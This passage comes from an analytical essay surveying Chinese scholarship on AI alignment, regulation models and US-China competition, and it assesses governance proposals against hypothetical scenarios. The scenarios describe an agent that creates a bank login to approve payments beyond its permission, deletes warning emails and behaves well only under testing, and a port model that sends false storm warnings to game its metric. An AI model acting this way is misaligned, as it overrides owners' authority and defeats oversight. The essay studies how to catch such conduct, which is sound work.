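G(t) = G₀ × (1/2)^(t/6)

G₀ is the number of reservoir gates the system controls at the start, and t is the time in months. A system that starts with 16 gates controls eight after six months and one after two years. The operators would have to keep staff who can run the other gates, or deliberately renew the system's powers. Either would reduce the dependence that worries Sun and Wang.

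The rule would not make the system safe while it still had 16 gates. A system with purposes of its own might also resist losing gates, and getting it to accept the loss is the same technical problem again. The proposal also fits poorly with equality, since people would decide how long their supposed equal may live.

### Chen Yun and the two philosophies

Chen Yun, a political scientist at Fudan University, sees alignment as one side of a larger dispute. *AI 时代的数智治理* (Chen, 2026) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between *value rationality*, which asks whether a goal is right, and *instrumental rationality*, which asks how to reach it efficiently. Chen thinks modern societies have become good at instrumental rationality but neglect value rationality.

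Chen sees the purest form of this neglect in effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Some of its supporters would accept AI replacing humanity as the next step in evolution, a view Chen calls social Darwinism across species. Chen contrasts the movement with "superalignment", the name OpenAI gave in 2023 to a team meant to learn how to align systems more intelligent than people. Chen treats superalignment as a form of humanism that puts human survival first, even if this slows progress.

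Chen calls for a new Renaissance as an alternative to the two usual stories about AI, technological utopia and doomsday. In a "humanistic manifesto", Chen proposes that AI stay silent in moments of art, solitude and mourning, and that city planners preserve some "inefficient" public places where strangers can meet by chance. Chen also proposes a global committee to regulate AI, and hopes that consumers who care about safety will restrain the accelerationists, as earlier consumer movements made companies accept duties to workers and the environment.

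These proposals are much closer to the superalignment camp than to the other side. Like that camp as Chen describes it, Chen wants humans to remain in charge and technology to develop cautiously. Chen rejects the fatalism of the doomsday story but takes its warnings seriously, arguing that the Club of Rome's 1972 forecast of ecological collapse helped prevent that collapse.

The objection is almost entirely political, because it concerns which goals should guide AI. Treating superalignment as a philosophy obscures the technical question of how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check. An accelerationist who wanted AI to cure diseases would also need to answer that question.

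Consumers are unlikely to provide one. They can notice a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, but not a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. One possible reason is that misuse causes scandals that customers and regulators can see.

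Chen is also too quick to attribute minds to AI systems. In early 2026, more than 1.5 million AI agents joined a chat site made for them, and some complained about their human "masters". Chen thinks these agents seemed to be expressing a self. But language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about resentful robots, so an agent could produce such a complaint without resenting anybody.

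### Who decides?

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent's research institute, makes the political objection most directly. Wang once defended the concept of value alignment but now argues, in *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*, that it rests on three false assumptions: that people can define their values, that humanity is a single subject, and that influence flows only from people to AI.

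Another objection is that alignment amounts to "value ghostwriting", in which a few private companies on the American West Coast write values for AI on behalf of humanity, and humanity barely knows what they have written. Wang Huanchao would replace alignment with deliberation, in which the people affected keep discussing what the values should be. Companies would have to publish who drafted their rules, who took part, and how they settle conflicts between principles.

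Publishing the drafters' names would be useful in any country, but Wang Huanchao discusses only American developers, though Tencent trains large models too. The charge of ghostwriting also applies to the core socialist values, which the Communist Party chose for everyone in China.

Deliberation would not remove the need for alignment either. If the farmers and the town spent a year agreeing on how to share the water, they would still need a system that did what they had agreed. Zilan Qian, who published the English translation, agrees that humanity is not one subject but objects in a note that alignment researchers are doing "real and very important work".

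A Marxist version of the political objection came from abroad. In May 2026 the social science journal of Jishou University, in Hunan province, published a translation of *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* by Federico Cugurullo, an Italian geographer at Trinity College Dublin. Cugurullo (2026) argues that people still control AI, but that a small number of powerful people and organisations control its development and make their decisions undemocratically.

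Cugurullo thinks talk of AI escaping control comes partly from an old habit of seeing life in machines that people do not understand. Marx described factory machinery as a monster with limbs and demonic power, but knew that a factory owner controlled it. Cugurullo argues that better algorithms and moral philosophy will not solve a problem of power. He says citizens should take part in decisions about AI and be able to refuse it, as protesters in San Francisco did in 2022 when they stopped the police from deploying armed robots.

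The translator, Pan Jinqian, is a doctoral student at a school of Marxism, where such an argument fits in easily. Publication shows that a Chinese journal considered the critique worth printing, but not that Chinese scholars agree with it or that the party endorses it. Besides attacking Western capitalism, the English original criticises Chinese city governments for excluding residents from decisions about AI. The Chinese version keeps studies of Chinese smart cities in its reference list and the complaint about undemocratic decisions in its abstract. A foreign author writing about AI in general may have more freedom to make that complaint than a Chinese author writing about a particular city.

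Cugurullo is right that companies and governments decide how much to spend on AI and when to release it, but people can control a technology's development without controlling how it behaves. In the *Emergent Misalignment* experiment, researchers chose the model, the data and the training method, and the model still did things they had not asked for.

China provides a larger test, because the government has told developers which values their models should uphold. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models using two questionnaires on moral and social values. The Chinese models tended to reinforce American values, possibly because they were trained on mostly English text and with American methods. Answers to a questionnaire may not predict behaviour, and some developers may have tried harder to block forbidden content than to instil official values.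 Still, the models did not reliably reflect the values the government had chosen, even though it has great power over the companies that built them.

### Chinese defences of alignment

Other Chinese authors accept that current methods have serious faults and want to improve them. In *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence*, Jin and Liu (2025) suggest building psychological mechanisms into AI, including theories of how people acquire values and make moral decisions. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin thinks the fault lies in large language models themselves. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, Xu argues that aligned AI should preserve the harmless preconceptions that make cultures different but remove harmful prejudices. Xu defines a prejudice as a preconception that someone keeps despite clear counterexamples, and thinks models such as DeepSeek cannot tell the two apart because they only imitate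 behaviour.

Xu's test works for beliefs about facts. If a system treats old people as unable to use computers, and continues to do so despite evidence of old programmers, it is prejudiced. But no counterexample can refute the view that farmers should get water before the town, so the test cannot settle most disputes about values.

Zhao Tingyang objects that people are bad models for AI to copy. In a 2025 talk, quoted in an online post by nfultz (2026), he warned that aligning AI with selfish, greedy and cruel humans risks "human species suicide". One reply is to align AI with only the best part of human morality.

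Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu (2026) argue in *人工智能价值对齐的目标：自然正义* that developers must build alignment in from the start because they cannot add it afterwards. They reject the values of individual users or communities as the target and instead choose "natural justice" (自然正义), which they consider the only moral law that really exists.

They define it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. A just player treats every similar encounter as one round of an endless game. The player cooperates in the first round, and afterwards rewards cooperation and punishes betrayal. A player who betrayed someone in the last round makes amends. In the reservoir example, the town would begin by sharing water fairly and hold some back if the farmers took too much. If the town had cheated the year before, it would return to its fair share.

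Gan and Peng derive this rule in three ways: from principles on which the world's cultures overlap, from Rawls's veil of ignorance, and from a thought experiment in social choice. This is a serious answer to the claim that humanity has no common values, since most societies have some idea of returning good for good. But the rule does not define what counts as betrayal. The farmers may think they deserve most of the water because they grow the food, while the town may think it does because it has more people. Each could then punish the other for cheating and believe it was following natural justice.

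The rule also works best between players who can hurt each other. The farmers and the town both need water, so each has a reason to keep the peace. The system that runs the gates doesn't need water, so neither side can punish it by closing them.

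## How do governance scholars propose that the state keep control?

If the people who depend on an AI system cannot punish it, someone else has to be able to stop it. Most Chinese governance scholars give at least part of that job to the state, but they disagree about how much officials can know about AI and how early they should act. Some want regulators to take small steps and correct them as they learn. Others would leave most of the work to companies and their users, and still others would prepare emergency stops in case of a disaster.

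### Agile governance

Xue Lan and Zhao Jing argued for "agile governance" (敏捷治理) in a 2019 article in *Chinese Public Administration* on emerging industries and their regulation. The term was already in international use. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) had called for new rules that would speed up the benefits of new technologies and reduce their harms. Agile governance was also the last of the eight principles that Xue's expert committee drafted in 2019.

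It addresses the problem of speed. In the *People's Daily* interview of July 2026, which Pekingnology (2026) published in English, Xue said that governments have to make laws carefully, so governance tends to lag behind technology. Societies once had decades, or even a century, to absorb an invention, but AI can arrive "like a tsunami".

Governance scholars propose that regulators act in small steps. Regulators would introduce a limited measure early, before they understand a technology well enough to write a complete law. They would then work out the details with the companies concerned and change the measure if it turns out to be wrong. They would depend on companies and users to tell them what is happening. Their main power would be the ability to tighten the rule later, and a mistake would do little harm because the measure was small.

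China has regulated AI in roughly this way, with rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes and other synthetic media in 2022, and generative AI in 2023. The generative AI rules are officially "interim" measures, which makes them easier to replace.

City governments use the same idea for everyday problems. Gu Limei and Song Yeqin (2023), in *超大城市敏捷治理的路径及其优化研究*, studied Shanghai's digital city-management system. They describe a loop in which officials sense or predict a problem, respond quickly and then deal with it. They thought Shanghai still needed to balance its goals and coordinate its work better. The loop suits problems like a burst water pipe, which neighbours will report within minutes, but with AI, sensing the problem is likely to be the hardest part.

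Two newer tools are meant to match regulation to the maturity of the technology. Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi (2026), in *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*, report that the outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the first to propose "sandbox" and "trigger-based" regulation for emerging industries. In a sandbox, companies test a product under supervision and with looser rules, which contains unknown risks. Trigger-based regulation suits mature products, and officials step in when a predefined event occurs.

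Huang and Qin studied electric cars, and the tools may not transfer easily to AI. Unlike a car, an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully. A trigger also works only if officials can see the event meant to set it off.

Xue divides the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, and the disruption of society as its use spreads. Xue worries most about loss of control, and thinks both misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear. Xue accepts that AI may become a powerful partner, but says people must keep ultimate control and never hand over value judgements.

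The interviewer asked whether a pause in AI development could work. Xue did not answer directly, but described a dangerous stage that a pause might prevent, in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody knows how capable it will become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," Xue said.

Self-improving AI would be hard to regulate in small steps. Xue praises China for introducing laws quickly when a problem emerges, but if AI began to improve itself, regulators might have no time to correct their first attempt. Xue says advance preparation is essential, but does not say who would watch for self-improvement or who could order a laboratory to stop.

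Xue also explains why China now has a special responsibility. Europe and the United States went through the earlier industrial revolutions first, often painfully, and the technologies were mature when they reached China. In AI, China is among the leaders and has to help find the way. It can no longer wait to learn from other countries' accidents, so a purely reactive approach is a more serious weakness than before.

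Xue says China has the companies and the talent for this role, and that political will matters even more. These claims should be read with some caution because the interviewer invited praise of China's leaders. Xue gives no example of a Chinese AI rule that failed and needed correcting, although correction is central to agile governance.

### Distributed governance

In *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), an economist and former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, argues that central rules cannot keep up by themselves, for three reasons. Officials understand a particular use of AI much less well than the people involved in it. Companies have stronger incentives to develop the technology than officials have to govern it. And a new rule takes longer to make than a new generation of the technology.

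Jiang Xiaojuan's main example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared between those dates and changed what the law had to deal with. At least 200 sets of AI principles existed by mid-2022, but Jiang, like Wang Yanyu, finds that such principles rarely lead to action.

Most of the examples of slow regulation come from outside China. China issued its rules for generative AI within eight months of ChatGPT's release, so a central government can regulate quickly if it takes one product at a time. But officials can write a rule quickly and still misunderstand what they are regulating.

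Jiang Xiaojuan instead proposes a network of voluntary "compliance communities". Companies, users or engineers who agree on an aim adopt common rules and use technical tools to check each other's compliance. Each community can be small and can change its rules without the agreement of the rest of the country. Members can leave, and if one community fails, the others continue.

The model comes partly from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmer Eric Raymond compared open-source development to a bazaar and development by a small, closed group to a cathedral. He argued that with enough people looking, every bug becomes easy to find.

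Six kinds of incentive are supposed to hold the communities together:

- Companies and their staff may share society's values and want to act on them.
- A company that loses its reputation may lose its users.
- Engineers' associations develop standards that their members respect.
- Technical tools make it possible to carry out a promise and check it.
- Users can switch to a rival's AI with a few taps.
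- A shared test can help a company sell its product in several countries with different rules.

The best example concerns reputation. In early 2025 the user agreement for Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant, gave the company a permanent, irrevocable and free right to use whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested and some called for a boycott. Between 1 and 5 March Tencent changed the agreement three times. It removed the words "permanent" and "irrevocable", stated that the content belonged to users or other rights holders, and stopped using it by default to improve the model. It also apologised. According to Jiang Xiaojuan, the government said nothing throughout.

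The case shows that users can discipline a very large company within a week, but they could read the agreement, unlike a hidden tendency in the model. The people harmed were also Tencent's own customers, who could threaten to leave. A factory that receives false orders from an agent it has never used can't make that threat.

Companies' shared tests address AI behaviour more directly. Ant Group, Tsinghua University, China Telecom and more than 20 other institutions, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, worked on a standard for testing the safety of AI agents in operation. It turns general principles into items that testers can measure, such as an audit of the agent's memory. Jiang Xiaojuan also cites the safety frameworks of leading American developers, under which a model capable of severe harm must not go into use without adequate safeguards. But a company can weaken its own framework,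 and a community has no legal force to stop it.

Jiang Xiaojuan accepts this limit but still gives the state a central role. She argues that public authorities should punish people who use AI for terrorism or other serious harm. For most products, she prefers punishing misuse to imposing a ban, just as governments punish stabbings but do not ban kitchen knives. She thinks military and financial uses need stricter controls in advance. She also wants the state to protect people who lose their jobs to AI, and to signal to investors and developers what it will tolerate.

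The most important proposal for control is that the state make transparency compulsory. Only developers really know how their systems work, so communities need help to judge them. Jiang Xiaojuan proposes letting the public question how platforms' algorithms are reviewed, and giving public bodies and selected researchers access to platforms' data.

In this division of labour, the list of tasks for the state does not include dealing with loss of control, although Jiang Xiaojuan writes that people generally regard it as the greatest potential risk. Punishment works on people who intend harm, but an AI system may escape control even if its developer intended none. Forcing developers to share what they know also helps little if they do not understand the system themselves.

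### Bottom-line design

In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, asks how to prevent AI's equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Weng wants designers to treat extreme scenarios as certain to happen, however unlikely they seem, and to prepare for them.

Weng gives two reasons why ordinary risk management is not enough. People and AI reach conclusions in such different ways that a doctor may not understand why a system gives weight to a rare symptom. AI also acts too fast for people to intervene. A self-driving car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, so it acts on a faulty sensor reading before anyone can correct it.

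Weng says governments usually manage a risk by watching how it develops (过程, "process") and trying to prevent or limit the harm (结果, "result"). Weng adds a step before and a step after these, which makes a chain of four: subject, process, result, process. The "subject" (主体) is whoever or whatever creates the risk, and the final "process" is what the harm goes on to cause, possibly for later generations. Weng sometimes uses "subject" for the organisation behind the technology and sometimes for the AI itself, a difference that matters because a court can fine only the organisation.

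Each link between these steps has its own standard, and the one between the subject and the process is *transparency*. Independent auditors would use standard tools to trace an AI system's decisions without publishing its source code. The system would also tell users what it was about to do and why, and warn them when they used it abnormally. Every piece of data would have a record of where it came from and how people had used it.

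*Prevention* connects the process to the result and contains most of the mechanisms for keeping control. Safety limits would change with conditions, and the developer would have to explain each change. Monitors would examine the system's underlying reasoning as well as its answers. If the system became extremely dangerous, a physical device independent of the software would cut it off, like a circuit breaker.

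The proposed institutional measures are equally strict. A model that can write code by itself would count as high-risk and face a monthly audit of its reasoning. Robot owners would pay a deposit in proportion to the damage their robots could do. Any region that detected an extreme danger could force similar systems worldwide to freeze particular functions until they passed a safety assessment. Developers would be liable for life for extreme failures.

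Weng also calls for backup systems. For example, a city that runs its water supply with advanced AI should keep a simple offline system that can take over. For each danger, developers would propose at least three safeguards that work in different ways, and outside testers would choose the best combination. Using different safeguards is sensible because three copies of the same one may all fail for the same reason.

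*Blocking* proposes a special tax on heavy users of electricity, a charge on each new AI system to help cover the ethical harm its predecessor did, and a requirement that companies that replace workers with machines pay to retrain them. These problems are serious, but they fit the Chernobyl metaphor poorly because they come more from the successful, ordinary use of AI than from a sudden disaster.

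Weng's proposal is more specific than similar ones. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, also wants safety measures from design to emergency response, but says only that this would need new legal and technical tools. Weng names the tools, which makes it easier to see which of them do not exist yet. Nobody can reliably read an advanced model's reasoning, so a monthly audit of it might miss a problem. Almost every leading model can now write code, so the high-risk category would include nearly all of them. The global freeze would require countries that distrust one another to let any one of them switch off the others' systems.

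Weng uses Chernobyl only as a warning about scale, but the accident is more useful as a lesson about emergency stops. In April 1986 the operators had disabled some of the reactor's protections to run a safety test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the design of the control rods made the power surge, which worsened the disaster. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the state that ran the reactor had not told the operators how dangerous it was. An emergency stop for AI would need realistic tests, and somebody outside the developer and the responsible ministry would need to see the results.

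### Three models of regulation

Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), of Peking University's law school, distinguish three models of how governments regulate AI in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*. In "paternal control" (家长式防控), which they associate with the European Union, the government acts like a protective parent and sets strict rules in advance. In "night-watchman care" (守夜人看护), the American model, existing agencies mostly step in after something has gone wrong. In "partner-type regulation" (伴侣型监管), which they find in both China and Britain, the government supports companies and watches them closely.

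They compare the models on four dimensions, as things stood in 2025:

| | European Union | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal tools** | One law for all sectors, with duties that depend on risk | Older laws, voluntary guidance and state laws | General principles, with binding laws in particular areas | Binding rules for particular technologies, with guidance |
| **Regulators** | New central bodies and national authorities | Existing agencies with little coordination | Existing regulators, with the data protection regulator filling gaps | Existing regulators, with the CAC in the lead |
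| **Courts** | Review companies and regulators | Decide individual cases under older law | Review the government's own use of AI | Support the regulators' aims, mainly in private disputes |
| **Local trials** | Limited by common rules | States and cities make their own rules | Regulators plan or approve trials | The centre directs trials and may extend them nationwide |

Ling and Ma pair China with Britain, noting that neither country has a single AI law or a new all-purpose AI regulator. Instead, existing regulators in both countries oversee particular uses, such as self-driving cars and deepfakes. Ling and Ma attribute this approach to strong central governments, which can step in when necessary and so do not need to settle everything in advance.

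Ling and Ma admit that the British and Chinese states behave differently. In Britain, Parliament and the courts set the hard limits, while regulators mostly issue guidance. In China, the regulators write the binding rules themselves. They add that a Chinese spouse usually interferes more in the other's life and career than a British one, and that the Chinese government likewise interferes more than the British government.

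These differences matter in court, where British judges restrained the state's use of facial recognition and Chinese judges restrained a business. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, which forced police forces across the country to reconsider it. In the Chinese case that Ling and Ma choose, the losing side was a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had scanned its visitors' faces. They say the court applied the Personal Information Protection Law, although it decided the case in 2020 and the law dates from 2021.

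China also has features of paternal control. Ling and Ma write that its rules in effect require prior permission for high-risk AI, and they compare its security reviews to European methods. A company must pass such a review before it offers a new generative AI service in China, while Britain had no such general requirement.

The categories are loose in other cases too. Ling and Ma class Saudi Arabia's government as a night watchman, though they describe it as working in partnership with technology companies and trying out AI in its own services. They class Singapore's government as a partner, though it relies mainly on voluntary guidance. Their classification seems to depend partly on how actively they think each government supervises, but they do not measure this.

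The comparison is most useful for understanding how regulators learn about problems, since regulators in both China and Britain keep in close contact with companies and can adjust their guidance as products change. It is misleading about who corrects the regulators, because a company or citizen in Britain has a better chance than one in China of getting a court to overrule the government. The authors derive the word "partner" from companionate marriage and companion animals, and say that the relationship need not be equal. But this groups relationships that the weaker partner can leave with ones that it cannot.

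Ling and Ma say they do not intend to rank the models, but they conclude that American regulation reacts too slowly and European regulation can stifle local companies. In their view, the main drawback of partnership is that it requires extra effort and a capable government. They think legislatures and courts mostly cannot do this work, so it must be done by expert officials with enough "human intelligence" to match and steer AI. They offer little evidence that officials in either country have this expertise. They also do not consider that a government may be reluctant to stop a company it funds and depends on for growth.

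### An agent that exceeds its permissions

Suppose 200,000 small shops in China use an AI agent to order stock and prepare payments. Only a shop's owner may approve its payments. Then an update makes the agent more persistent in finishing its tasks. When an owner is slow to reply, the agent creates a second login to the shop's bank account and approves the payment itself. The bills are genuine, so at first nobody loses money.

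This example leaves aside any official rules written specifically for agents. Under **agile governance**, the regulator probably learns of the problem from a few owners who notice a strange login and complain. It calls in the developer, and they agree to switch off payments for two weeks while engineers correct the update. If the correction blocks honest payments too, the regulator can revise it. The regulator can stop the agent throughout the country, but only after enough people have noticed the problem and complained, and owners who are pleased that their bills are paid on time may not do so.

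Under **distributed governance**, more people are in a position to notice a problem. Owners compare experiences online, a tester reproduces the fault, and a bank notices that two people seem to be using an account from the same computer. The bank can block the second login within an hour without asking permission, and the testers can add the trick to their shared test for agents. But nobody in the network can make every bank do the same or make the developer withdraw a popular product.

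In **bottom-line design**, auditors should find the problem before the update reaches the shops. If they miss it, a monitor should detect the agent planning to create a login, and a separate device should cut off its access to payments. The shops then pay their bills with a simple offline program. The authorities may also freeze payments by similar agents worldwide. A worldwide freeze is the fastest and most complete stop, but a false alarm would block all the same payments and could leave millions of suppliers unpaid.

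Under **partner-type regulation**, the developer already has regular contact with regulators. In China, regulators can inspect the developer's algorithms, demand its source code, order it to suspend the service, and bring in the central bank and the police. In Britain, the data protection regulator could act if the agent misused personal data. The government's AI Security Institute could study the agent but, as a research body, could not order anyone to stop it. A British court would be more likely than a Chinese one to correct a regulator's mistake.

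The agent could hide what it is doing by deleting the bank's warning emails from the owner's inbox and never creating a login when it recognises a test. Complaints would then stop, so the agile regulator would have nothing to respond to and online communities would have little to discuss. If the partner regulator asked the developer, the developer would honestly reply that everything looks normal. Reading the source code would not help much either, because the behaviour comes from what the model learned in training.

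Only Weng's design includes tools meant for looking inside the agent, but they are unreliable here. The agent itself may write the message that tells the owner what it intends to do, and it could leave out the second login. The cut-off device still works, but somebody has to know when to use it.

The best remaining evidence is in the bank's records, which the agent cannot delete. A bank could also refuse to create any new login unless the owner confirmed it in person. This would fit Weng's call for different kinds of safeguards and Jiang Xiaojuan's hope that people close to a problem will solve it. It would work even if nobody understood why the agent wanted the login, but only for actions that must go through a bank.

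Finally, suppose the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy, and thousands of people already do. The agile regulator and the developer can correct the official service, but that doesn't change the copies. Chinese authorities can order websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running them, but they cannot easily stop a copy running on a shop's own computer or on a server abroad.

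Weng's freeze would require a remote switch in every copy, and anyone with the weights and some skill could remove the switch. Lifetime liability might have persuaded the developer not to publish the weights, but it cannot undo their release. Distributed governance is the most effective approach once the weights are public. Banks can refuse the second login from any copy, and independent researchers can study the weights without the developer's permission. But each bank, shop and supplier has to protect itself, and a modified copy may do something that none of them expects.

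No one can stop every copy of an agent once its weights are published. Weng proposes that independent testers examine the agent before then. China's security review applies to new services for the public, so it may not cover the publication of weights. Jiang Xiaojuan relies partly on developers' promises to withhold dangerous models. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could get past all three safeguards.

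## Can AI be controlled when states compete?

A government can order domestic websites to remove a published model, but not foreign ones. It may also hesitate to restrain its own developers if it expects a rival to let theirs move ahead. Chinese scholars of international relations therefore ask what competing states could agree to control. Many start with nuclear weapons, the best-known case of enemies agreeing to limit a dangerous technology.

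### The nuclear analogy

The comparison has influential supporters. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for controlling the most capable AI much as governments control nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison wanted to use the lessons of nuclear arms control to prevent an AI arms race. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

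Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). One of the two errors they find in it is treating both as the same kind of "disruptive technology" (颠覆性技术). People group them together because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that is little evidence that they are alike or that methods for managing one would work for the other.

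Su and Jia describe three differences:

- Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a few fixed uses. AI grew through open research, and its value depends on people using it in many fields.
- A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but not always where it is. With AI, nobody knows in advance what the danger is or where it will appear, which they call "common ignorance" (共同无知).
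- Nuclear control relies on a central authority, while many overlapping bodies and national rules already govern AI.

They fear that the analogy will turn AI into a matter of national security and lead governments to close off open models. Governments might also put so much money into AI that they miss the next important technology.

The other error is to treat the present as a second Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union barely traded, and each tended to see the other's gain as its own loss. China and the United States depend on each other economically, and other countries now matter more. Su and Jia think the comparison can create the hostility it describes, and that American hawks use it for this purpose. It may also lead weaker countries to recall that the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and to rush ahead with AI before a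 similar treaty covers it.

Su and Jia want flexible rules that many governments, companies and scientists help to write, rather than nuclear-style control. Regulators would focus on the components that allow AI to spread, not on finished products. Experts would calm the public by comparing AI to something less alarming, such as electricity, food safety or the sweetener aspartame, which is useful mainly as an ingredient in other things.

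Su and Jia's argument is more convincing as a warning about analogies than as a plan. If everyone is ignorant of AI's dangers, as they say, then they can't know that the public is too afraid. Comparing AI to aspartame could mislead people as badly as comparing it to a bomb.

### A defence of the analogy

Defenders could reply that the comparison with nuclear technology only requires AI to depend on a scarce ingredient that governments can track. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, much as a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), of Fudan University, report that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market for high-end training chips and that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres in mid-2025. Chips are also the kind of component that Su and Jia want regulators to watch.

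The history also supports the nuclear analogy more than Su and Jia suggest. They note that crises such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed states towards nuclear control, and that AI has had no such shock. But the IAEA was founded in 1957, five years before that crisis. The Cold War is also an encouraging precedent in one respect, because enemies signed arms treaties with each other.

This defence works best for training new models. Published weights, unlike uranium, cost almost nothing to copy, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. Even an inspector who counted every chip in a data centre would not know whether the model running on them would obey its operators. Nuclear inspectors mainly need to find out who has the material, because a warhead does not act on its own. To control AI, governments would also need to know how it behaves,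 and neither side of this debate offers a way to find out.

### Qi Haotian's four kinds of relation

China and the United States race each other in some areas of AI and cooperate in others. Qi Haotian (2025), of Peking University, tries to explain why in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"). Qi classifies risks by their *level* (风险水平), which is how much harm they could do, and their *identifiability* (风险可识别度), which is how likely people are to recognise them. A bug that leaks data is fairly easy to identify because testers can look for it. Gradual effects on culture are much harder to identify, as are the effects of two complex systems interacting.

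Qi argues that states find it easier to cooperate when they can both see a danger, and suspect each other when they cannot. The level of the risk affects how far the cooperation or hostility goes. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of relation, shown here with Qi's own cases:

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | **Regulatory prevention** (监管防控), a defensive kind of cooperation: AI and nuclear weapons; data protection between the EU and Japan, and the EU and Canada | **Joint development** (协同发展), active cooperation: Chinese-German digital factories; smart farming; smart cities |
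| **Harder to identify** | **Racing and confrontation** (竞赛对抗): the US-China contest over large models; cyber operations; lethal autonomous weapons | **Cautious isolation** (谨慎隔离), a tendency to separate: AI's electricity use; entertainment and the creative industries |

States may also disagree about how serious a risk is. Qi writes that China and the European Union take data security more seriously than the United States does. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and a new one followed only after the United States had strengthened its protections. Qi also writes that friction over autonomous weapons is more likely because the United States stresses keeping them controllable while Russia stresses the advantage they bring.

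Qi has no separate box for loss of control (失控), but the word appears in both high-risk boxes, once for AI in nuclear forces and once for autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Losing control of a frontier model would clearly be a high risk. If testers could reliably catch a model that was going to escape, the risk would belong in the upper box, where even rivals have a reason to cooperate. But some models may behave well because they recognise a test, so for now the risk belongs in the lower box, where Qi expects a race. Qi allows relations between states to change as dangers become easier to identify, so better tests for loss of control could help diplomats as well as engineers.

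However, the scheme is inconsistent about its best example. Qi's definition treats complex military applications and systems that advise decision-makers as hard to identify, but the table puts AI and nuclear weapons among the easier cases. If Qi put them there because states already cooperate on them, the scheme only describes that cooperation. A better explanation for the cooperation may be that everyone can picture an accidental nuclear war, even though nobody can reliably find the fault that would start one. If so, governments might cooperate on loss of control once they agreed on what the disaster would look like.

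The risk of losing control also makes an AI race different from a missile race, in which the country that builds better weapons first may be safer than its rival. The first country to build an AI system it cannot stop may be the first to suffer from it. This should make governments more cautious, unless each believes that only its rival's engineers would make such a mistake.

### Sovereign AI

Many governments have responded to the competition by trying to build their own AI. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted "sovereign AI", a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Zhang and Chen point out that the idea helps Nvidia sell chips. They use "sovereign AI" for a broader strategy in which the state leads the industry, manages its risks and seeks a say in international rules.

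Zhang and Chen base their case for the state on the difficulty of controlling AI. Like Xue Lan and Jiang Xiaojuan, they argue that laws cannot keep up with the technology. Even a model's designers cannot fully predict or explain its behavior, so it is hard to establish who is responsible when it causes harm. Technology companies have the data and computing power, but they do not make decisions openly or democratically, and their interests may conflict with the public's. Zhang and Chen conclude that the state must make the final decision.

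Zhang and Chen take the idea of a final decision from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the "state of exception", an emergency in which the normal rules no longer work. Zhang and Chen think AI makes such emergencies more likely. They also cite the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who used the same concept to warn that governments turn emergency powers into an ordinary way of ruling. AI could give governments a permanent excuse to do this, because it gets ahead of the law every few months.

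The argument's premises support the view that a public authority has a better claim than a company to decide what happens in an emergency, but they do not show that the authority could control the system. Zhang and Chen themselves write that uncontrollable models weaken the state's ability to decide.

Suppose a country trains a model in a state data centre and uses it to manage the country's largest port. No foreign supplier can cut it off, and no company can refuse the minister's orders. The model is told to shorten the queue of ships, and it learns to send captains false storm warnings so that their ships wait far out at sea and are not counted. The country fully owns the model but has lost control of it under Li Qiang's definition. Once officials discover the false warnings, ownership will let them switch the model off without asking a foreign company. But ownership could also delay the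 discovery if the ministry that should check the model has already publicly claimed it as a success.

Zhang and Chen's two case studies, of Brazil and Indonesia, do not test this kind of control. Brazil announced a plan in 2024 to invest $4 billion in AI, and its Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk. Brazil has also welcomed foreign investment, including 14.7 billion reais from Microsoft. Indonesia has an AI strategy that runs to 2045, a data protection law and plans for a sovereign AI fund. In 2025 the Indonesian payments company GoTo Financial moved its systems to Alibaba Cloud's data centre in Jakarta, keeping its data in the country.

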